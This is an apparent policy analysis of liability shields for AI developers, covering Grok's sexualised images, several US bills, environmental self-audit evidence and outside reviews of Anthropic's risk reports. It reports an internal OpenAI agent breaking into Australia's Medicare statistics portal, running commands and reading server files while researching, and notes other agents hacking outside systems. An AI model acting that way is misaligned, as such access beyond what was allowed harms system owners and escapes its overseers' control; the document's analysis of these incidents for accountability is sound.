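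Unlike the order to remove images, the order to review Grok was aimed at the source of the harm. X could delete a picture within hours of a complaint while Grok made another for the next user. But the threat to withdraw immunity suited the removal order better, because the immunity covers third-party information, and it was always doubtful whether that included pictures made by the group's own software. Elon Musk, who controls the group, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treats Grok as a tool and the user as the only author, and a developer that wants a platform's immunity must defend the same position.

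No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 79 covered the images. Officials found X's first response inadequate and asked for more. Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* reports that, on 11 January, government sources said X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. These figures do not show how many images Grok was still making. xAI also restricted Grok's image tools that month, which addressed the cause more directly. The restrictions cannot be attributed to India alone, because the company was facing a backlash in many countries at once.

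Other governments have relied on rules about making intimate images of people without their consent, which avoid the argument over who counts as an intermediary. Making such images has been an offence in Britain since February 2026. Jess Asato, a British MP, has asked a court to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). In the US, Minnesota banned AI "nudification" in May. xAI sued days before the law was due to take effect, and a judge refused to block the ban. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the court as finding that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images.

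Victims are also suing in the United States. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned their photos into child sexual abuse material. Their case could test the limits of Section 230, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. Four other people have brought a proposed class action in San José, which xAI wants to move to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

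### The Medicare breach

The Grok dispute at least involved content that someone could delete. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website while researching medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This one was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

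OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that nobody believed it had accessed personal information, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports.

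OpenAI was slow to disclose the incident. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited another 29 days before emailing the agency on 10 September. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not notice it for about a day and a half. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better. One of its executives repeated the apology to Australian parliamentarians in October and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

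A takedown rule could not have helped in the Australian case, because there was no post to remove and no customer who had misused the product. Under Indian law, a company has a few hours to act after the person who discovers the harm reports it, but in Australia the company discovered the harm and the victim did not know about it for 83 days.

### Five differences

The table separates the two ways a developer can become involved in harm, because they compare differently with a platform.

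| | Platform hosting a user's post | Developer whose customer misuses a model | Developer whose system acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the harm | The user | The user and the model | The model, sometimes with no outside user |
| Whether notice can undo it | Often, if few copies exist | Sometimes, but not for downloaded models | Rarely |
| How often and how large | Frequent, mostly small | Frequent small harms, and possibly rare disasters | Small so far, possibly very large |
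| Whether outsiders can check | Partly, by testing the service | Partly, by testing the public model | Hardly at all during training |
| Whether the firm could pay | Usually | Usually, but not for a disaster | Usually, but not for a disaster |

**Who creates the harm.** Ball's proposed liability shield covers only claims over customers' misuse, where a developer most resembles a platform. The resemblance is still partial, because a model may supply skills that the customer lacks, whereas a platform does not help write its users' posts. Kierans and colleagues favour the rule for nuclear plants, whose operators stay liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. When an AI agent acts alone, someone other than the agent has to be held responsible. The Ninth Circuit ruled in the summer of 2026 that under federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, gains access to a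 computer, and Techdirt points out that deciding which person is hard. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI had built the agent, run it and left off the safeguards.

In one respect, developers can respond to notice more effectively than platforms. Deleting a post removes only that post, but changing a model that runs on the developer's own computers can prevent the same misuse by every customer. Developers lose this advantage once people have downloaded the model. Ball notes that those people can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power, and that the developer usually cannot monitor what they do with it. Nor can changing a model recover stolen data or reverse an attack.

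A regulator can track how often and on what scale people use AI to make sexualised images or commit fraud, much as it can track harmful posts. It can't do this for the disasters that worry Kierans and colleagues most, such as those caused by a misaligned system with access to critical infrastructure. Small incidents may give some warning. By August 2026, OpenAI's tools had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had admitted something similar. But nobody knows how the rate of small intrusions relates to the chance of a catastrophic one.

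Outsiders can check a public product more easily than an unreleased model. Anyone can submit a test advertisement to YouTube or ask a public chatbot for something it should refuse, and researchers could estimate Grok's output because its output was public. But a developer's most important precautions may concern models that it hasn't released, and Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The Australian government did not detect the intrusion into its own portal before OpenAI reported it. Oversight is easier in one respect, since Ball observes that only a few firms build frontier models, so an inspector would have far fewer companies to visit than India has intermediaries.

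Large AI companies can afford ordinary lawsuits. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). In its first quarterly filing, it reported $354 million for probable losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*. Both sums may include cases unrelated to Grok.

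But if a developer with $50 billion in assets caused a disaster with $1 trillion of harm, victims would recover at most 5% of their losses. That is far below the 60% at which the firm in the invented example began to do safety work in return for immunity. The developer's reason to do that work would instead be protection from everyday lawsuits. A legislature that wanted precautions against disasters might therefore have to bar claims by people with smaller injuries, such as the teenagers suing xAI.

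### Which lessons carry over

The evidence about paperwork applies best to AI developers because it concerns how companies respond to conditions, not what they sell. Twitter hired three officers when the government threatened its immunity, and X deleted accounts. A developer would have the same reason to start with whatever is easiest to show an official, and more opportunity to stop there, since outsiders see less of its work. Using internal records in court, as in the Cox litigation, could partly remedy this. A court could learn from a developer's training logs what the company did in practice, as one did from Cox's emails, and OpenAI's staff found the Medicare breach once they looked at the company's records.

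The value of immunity also depends on the liability a company would face without it, as the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling showed, and the law on harm from AI is less settled than copyright law was. If courts reject most claims against developers, as the judge did in *Bouck*, few developers will accept demanding conditions for immunity. They will have more reason to accept them if *Garcia* is a better guide to how courts will rule.

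Takedown deadlines are relevant to AI developers only if their services also host what their models make. The evidence on over-removal is only partly relevant. A chatbot company worried about liability might refuse lawful requests, much as the news sites in Dara's experiment deleted lawful comments. But the person it refuses is a customer who can go to a competitor. Unlike the news sites, the company therefore has a commercial reason to correct the mistake. For this reason, the error rates reported by Dara and by Urban and colleagues are not useful for estimating how often chatbots would refuse lawful requests.

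The actual-knowledge rule would be the most dangerous one to copy for AI developers. It spares a platform from inspecting everything its users post, but it would reward a developer for not knowing what its own product does. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach by searching its records of past runs, and under an actual-knowledge rule it would have been legally safer not to search.

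## What liability shields have been proposed for AI developers?

No liability shield for frontier AI developers appears to have become law in the United States by early December 2026. The boldest proposal, an Illinois bill from February, would have barred most lawsuits over AI disasters if the developer published documents about its safety practices. It stalled in May, and Illinois instead passed a law requiring outside audits. A federal bill from July would give immunity to the organisations that check developers' safety, but not to the developers. Federal liability proposals from October would make developers easier to sue.

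### The Illinois waiver

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of damage to property. It must also happen in one of two ways. Either the model causes or materially enables the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

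A developer could therefore fail to take due care, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that courts do not usually consider the defendant's state of mind in cases about highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, who called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get so much protection in return for so little.

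The waiver covers only the largest harms, so a developer can owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a model acting alone hacks a payment network, and its developer was careless but not reckless. The developer could owe the full amount if the damage comes to $900 million, but would owe nothing if it comes to $1.1 billion. In court, the developer might argue that the damage was worse than the victims claimed. Ball's middle version of a shield instead gives less protection above a threshold of harm.

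The definition also excludes some disasters, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack that a criminal carries out by personally directing a model. The attack involves none of the listed weapons, and the model does not act without human intervention. The developer would have no immunity under this bill for that attack, but it would if the criminal had used the same model to make nerve gas.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would concern it, what precautions it takes and how it protects the model from theft. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer must disclose "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could say it will use none. It must also give an "illustrative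 summary" of what it might do if a model proved dangerous, but this doesn't commit it to taking any of those steps.

The duty to follow the protocol is the most useful condition, because a court could compare what the developer promised with what it did, as judges did with Cox's policy on repeat infringers. But the duty applies only "prior to the release", so a developer that stopped monitoring its model a week after release would apparently stay immune, even though the protocol must describe how it will monitor released models. The text is also unclear about models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, since both conditions refer to a release.

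### Exemptions and redactions

A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks of critical harm between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This would sensibly spare companies from repeating the paperwork for every minor update, but the wording also exempts models that are more than minor updates.

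The earlier model must have been evaluated, but it need not have passed. Suppose tests show that a developer's first model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer expects its second model to be equally dangerous. There is then no material difference between the two, and the developer need not publish a protocol or a report for the second. The exemption also depends on what the developer foresees, and a developer that does little testing before it compares the models will foresee less. The word "reasonably" would let a court reject an absurd prediction, but only after a disaster. The text does prevent a long chain of exemptions, because each new model must resemble one that the developer evaluated, not just the exempt model before it.

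The bill would also treat a developer as having met the conditions if it qualified under another system:

- It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements in the codes of practice under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act.
- It could sign an agreement with a federal agency that gives the agency access to its models, helps it evaluate them, and lets the government release information about evaluations of public models.
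- It could comply with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework.

The first two routes also require the developer to have produced a protocol much like the one Illinois describes. The European route requires the developer to promise to be bound, but does not expressly require it to keep that promise. The federal route requires the developer to open its models to evaluators, but not to act on what they find. A developer whose model alarmed the evaluators could release it anyway and remain immune, unless a court decided that ignoring the warning was reckless.

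These routes would also have rewarded developers for things they were already doing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already required the largest companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Illinois treated that law as substantially similar, a company could have earned the waiver just by complying with SB 53. By May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI, the federal government's AI evaluator, test models before release. If those agreements contained the terms Illinois wanted, the companies needed only a protocol and a certificate for the state's attorney general. The bill makes a materially false certificate a violation but sets no penalty for it.

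Developers could black out parts of both documents to protect the model's security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". They would not have to explain the redactions or show anyone the full versions. A company could regard most of its safety testing as proprietary, so readers might not be able to tell whether its protocol was thorough. No official would review either document in advance, and the first independent review would probably happen in a lawsuit after a disaster.

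As part of an Illinois statute, the waiver could not by itself prevent claims under other states' laws. The Act would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and it contains no rule for lawsuits over harm that occurred before then.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had been seeking part of this arrangement since the previous year. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor to request what the letter's subject line called *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Such recognition would let a company satisfy a state's safety rules by following federal or international ones. It would not protect the company from claims by people its products had injured. SB 3444's European and federal routes closely resembled what OpenAI wanted, but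 the bill attached them to a waiver of liability.

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson told Wired that the company supported the approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Munis reports. "All" was an exaggeration, since developers would have stayed liable for smaller disasters and for any they caused recklessly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

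OpenAI reversed its position in mid-May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards but had been silent on the safe harbour, and that some people had mistaken that silence for an endorsement.

Her explanation is hard to accept in full. SB 3444 does not require any developer to publish anything. The protocol and the report are only conditions of the waiver, so there was no separate transparency rule for OpenAI to support. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer, though this does not prove that OpenAI wrote the waiver or asked for it. The public record supports only the narrower conclusion that OpenAI asked states to recognise other governments'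 safety rules, endorsed a bill that combined this with immunity, and disowned the immunity after a month of criticism.

The bill never reached a vote. The Senate set a committee deadline in March and extended it three times, according to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). On 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, where bills wait for a hearing. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current General Assembly ends, unless legislators revive it.

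### Audits without immunity

On 21 May, the day before SB 3444 went back to committee, the Illinois Senate passed a different AI bill, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that the General Assembly completed its work on the bill on 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

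The Illinois law places its heaviest requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, describe each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred.

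The audit goes beyond what California and New York require, but the auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own plan, so a company that promises little could pass. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

Illinois gave developers no immunity in return. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top group and far less for the leaders. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that private citizens cannot sue for a breach of the Act. Someone injured by a model therefore cannot base a lawsuit on a missing audit, but the ban on private suits does not by itself take away an ordinary negligence claim.

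SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, which is close to what OpenAI had asked California for. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. SB 3444 would have let a developer comply by giving federal evaluators access, without an audit.

### Errors in professional work

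A year earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced a narrower shield, the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). It would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients. If a radiologist's AI tool missed a tumour, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. The Act would override state law on such claims. It would not protect a developer that acted recklessly, committed fraud or sold the tool for use outside professional work. A member of the public who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice could sue the developer as before.

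In return, the developer must publish a model card describing the system's training data, test results, intended uses and limits. It must also publish a model specification containing the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including the hidden text the system receives before a user types anything and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. Finally, the developer must publish clear documentation for professionals, covering the tool's known failures and the work it suits.

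These documents could do more good than the Illinois ones because they go to someone who can use them. A radiologist who knows that a tool misses small tumours can personally check scans for them, and has a strong reason to do so because radiologists remain liable. Developers may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The bill does not appoint anyone to check whether the documents are accurate.

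It does require the model card to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If one company publishes detailed test results, its competitors may have to match them to stay immune. But if all of them publish vague ones, a vague card will be enough, and the industry will have set its own legal standard, much as American employers did in Edelman's research.

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. Suppose it learns on 1 June that its tool misses a particular tumour. If the tool misses one on 20 June, the developer is still immune, although a court might call the delay reckless. If the tool misses another on 10 July and the developer still hasn't published an update, the developer can lose its immunity, but only if the missing update caused the harm. This makes Lummis's bill more proportionate than India's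 Rule 7, because the wording of Rule 7 does not require that a breach cause harm.

However, the deadline starts only when the developer "discovers" the failure, so it has the same flaw as an actual-knowledge rule, and the bill does not require testing after release.

Lummis's bill went to a committee in 2025, and no vote appears to have followed. It was written to take effect on 1 December 2025 but had not become law by then.

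### Certified private governance

Ball's 2025 proposal would address the lack of independent checking by having a government body license private organisations to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection against claims over customers' misuse.

Developers could choose their certifier, so if certifiers compete for fees, the most lenient may attract the most customers. Ball relies on the government to prevent this by supervising certifiers and revoking the licence of any that ignores violations. The protection therefore depends on the certifier's judgement of the developer and the government's judgement of the certifier. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act requires either judgement before a developer can claim immunity.

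California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar idea in a 2025 bill, SB 813. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and early versions of the bill would have made certified developers harder to sue over personal injury and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. In the spring of 2026, Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222, which Transformer describes as a voluntary pilot programme for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems.

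### Immunity for the verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposal whose text dates from 22 July, would make verification compulsory. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, developed it with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. They released an earlier draft in June, the Great American AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes as combining published safety plans with audits and civil penalties.

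The July bill sorts developers by size. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year. A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

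The auditor and the verifier have different jobs. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework, and the company's conduct more broadly, are good enough. It has access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. The process runs as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends the company and the Commerce Department a report listing weaknesses and recommended fixes.
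2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the company sends the department a summary that includes the opinion.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. For less urgent problems, a company would have to respond to recommendations, but the text itself does not require the company to carry them out. The department would decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory.

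The bill's test of adequacy is also loose. A company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring enormous economic benefits could pass while carrying a risk that many people would refuse, and the bill does not explain how a verifier should weigh the benefits against the risk.

The bill does contain a liability shield, but it protects the verifier. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the organisation that assessed it if that organisation was licensed at the time. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Victims who lost only property therefore have no claim against the verifier. A verifier that acted consistently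 with its legal obligations cannot, by definition, have committed wilful misconduct. Victims cannot demand the verifier's internal documents until the court has had a chance to dismiss the case.

The sponsors' overview, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, does not mention this immunity. It was probably included because few organisations would agree to assess a frontier model if one mistake could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But it gives victims almost no way to punish a careless verifier, which leaves the job to the Commerce Department. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it.

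Developers get no comparable protection, since no clause limits their liability to people they injure. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, this provision is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the new Illinois audit requirement would probably not survive. But the bill preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, which would include ordinary negligence law.

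Certification could still help a developer in court. A company sued for negligence would surely show the jury a favourable report from its verifier, and judges might come to defer to such reports as they deferred to employers' complaint procedures. An unfavourable report would help the victims, if their lawyers could obtain it.

Because verification is compulsory, Congress would not need to offer immunity to get companies to participate. It would rely on penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. The bill had not become law by early December, and there appears to have been no vote on it.

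The table compares the proposals that offer someone protection from lawsuits.

| Proposal | Who is protected, and from what | What they must do | Who checks | What ends the protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, from claims over critical harms | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release | Nobody in advance | Intent, recklessness, unmet conditions or overlapping federal rules | Back in the Assignments Committee since 22 May 2026 |
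| RISE Act | Developers, from claims over errors in professional work | Publish a model card, a specification and guidance, and update them within 30 days | Nobody in advance | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or a harmful failure to update | Introduced in 2025, no apparent vote |
| Ball's proposal | Certified developers, from claims over customers' misuse | Meet a private body's standards | A private body licensed by government | Losing the certificate, or serious misconduct | A proposal for legislators, not a bill |
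| California SB 813, early versions | Certified developers, partly, from claims over injury and property damage | Meet a private body's standards | A private body designated by the state | Losing the certificate | Did not pass in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers, from claims over catastrophes | Hold a licence when they assess the model | The Commerce Department | Wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures | Bill text of July 2026, no apparent vote |

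### Proposals to make developers pay

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that is almost the reverse of SB 3444. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters above a similar threshold: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI model autonomously committed a crime that killed 120 people, its developer would owe full damages under the institute's bill however careful it had been, but could owe nothing under SB 3444 even if it had been careless.

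The institute argues that frontier AI resembles blasting or handling toxic chemicals, where serious danger remains even after reasonable precautions. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The comparison with blasting is open to question, since nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe as well as engineers know the dangers of explosives. The argument about evidence is stronger, as the Medicare breach illustrates.

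Several provisions address a developer's likely defences. A developer could not argue that the model "acted on its own". If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable disasters for five years, including those caused by modified copies. Companies can already shift some of their liability by contract, without legislation, but contracts that pass the cost to a developer's business customers would be void.

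The institute's bill would still work poorly for the largest disasters. According to its summary, a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could cover. A developer couldn't pay for that much harm either, so strict liability would face Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The summary lists no requirement to carry insurance or set money aside.

Members of Congress have proposed less sweeping versions. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems. People could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn, and contracts could not waive their rights, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes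 to AI Liability* (2026).

After a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, legislators turned their attention to agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October 2026 that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack. Six days later, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for catastrophic risks the same day.

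Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have outsiders examine the largest developers before a disaster, and her CLAIM Act would help people recover their losses afterwards. She did not offer developers relief from the CLAIM Act in return for accepting outside examination.

| Proposal | What it would do to developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Require audits and incident reports, with state penalties | Law, in effect from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
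| AI LEAD Act | Apply product liability | Federal bill from 2025, not enacted |
| Trump America AI Act | Create a duty of care | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Impose strict liability for catastrophes | Model text for legislators |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026, not enacted |
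| CLAIM Act | Make lawsuits by third parties easier | Draft from October 2026 |

Any federal bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of exempting AI companies from liability. By then OpenAI, the idea's best-known supporter, had disowned the Illinois waiver and no longer publicly supported an exemption. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

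The administration has also threatened developers. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay but did not specify a penalty. The demand was much like the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule but lacked the Act's definitions, 72-hour deadline and fines.

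Relying on existing law works only if it makes developers pay, which is uncertain. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents at all. Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for the harm these agents cause or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

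A developer that expects to win in court has little reason to want immunity. Bills like the CLAIM Act could make developers less confident of winning, and so make a later offer of immunity more attractive, whether or not the bills' sponsors intend to make one.

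## Which conditions would reward safety rather than paperwork?

A legislature that offers AI developers protection from lawsuits has to decide what the condition requires, who checks compliance, how much protection developers get, what happens after a breach and who can change the terms. Experience in other industries is relevant to all five choices. The evidence is best on who checks, because American environmental regulators have rewarded companies for policing themselves since 1995. Studies of that policy suggest that self-policing works best where inspectors also monitor the companies.

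### Self-reports or outside checks

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers penalties for companies that report their own violations. It drops the punitive part of the fine if a company finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it. If the company finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, it gets a 75% reduction in that part. The agency can still take back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and it gives no relief for repeat violations or those that cause serious harm. By 1999, companies had disclosed violations at more than 1,800 facilities.

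In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), Michael Toffel, of Harvard Business School, and Jodi Short, a law professor, tested whether companies that report their own violations really police themselves. They compared facilities that had reported violations with similar facilities that had not. The facilities that had reported went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less often afterwards, and the improvement suggests that they deserved the lighter treatment.

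Short and Toffel next studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if the facilities had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

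Companies chose whether to report, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. It is also unclear how much inspections encourage reporting. Short and Toffel found in earlier work that facilities reported more often after a recent inspection or prosecution, but other researchers found no evidence of this. Companies may also report small violations strategically, because reporting lowers their chance of a later inspection. The violations companies disclosed were mostly minor and more often involved missing paperwork than emissions.

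If AI developers behaved the same way, they would readily report a late document but keep quiet about an alarming test result. The companies that most needed to change would be the least likely to keep their promises. A voluntary liability shield would therefore work best alongside inspections of every frontier developer, including those that decline the shield.

Outside checks have problems too. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only a fourth-level audit could rule out serious deception by the company, so no auditor could currently meet a law that required that degree of certainty. Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers,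 and that a separate body audit the auditors.

### Whether developers' safety reports are reliable enough

Anthropic's safety reports have had unusually close outside scrutiny. In February 2026 it published a risk report that covered, among other dangers, its models automating AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged in May that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and that answers to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the report, which suggests that outside review can improve these documents.

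The next report, in August, understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One threshold in the company's safety framework is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

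METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models covered posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A lawyer could defend "not yet by a factor of 2", because 1.97 is less than 2. The public statement misled readers mainly by leaving out the company's doubt, and a rule against false statements would probably not catch that omission.

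Outsiders could not establish the number either. METR staff had access to internal data from August to October, and most of them concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. If immunity depended on whether the true figure was above two, a developer and its opponents could both find experts to support them.

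Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also had to take much of its conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may justify withholding it from competitors, but not from a court or regulator deciding whether the company has earned immunity.

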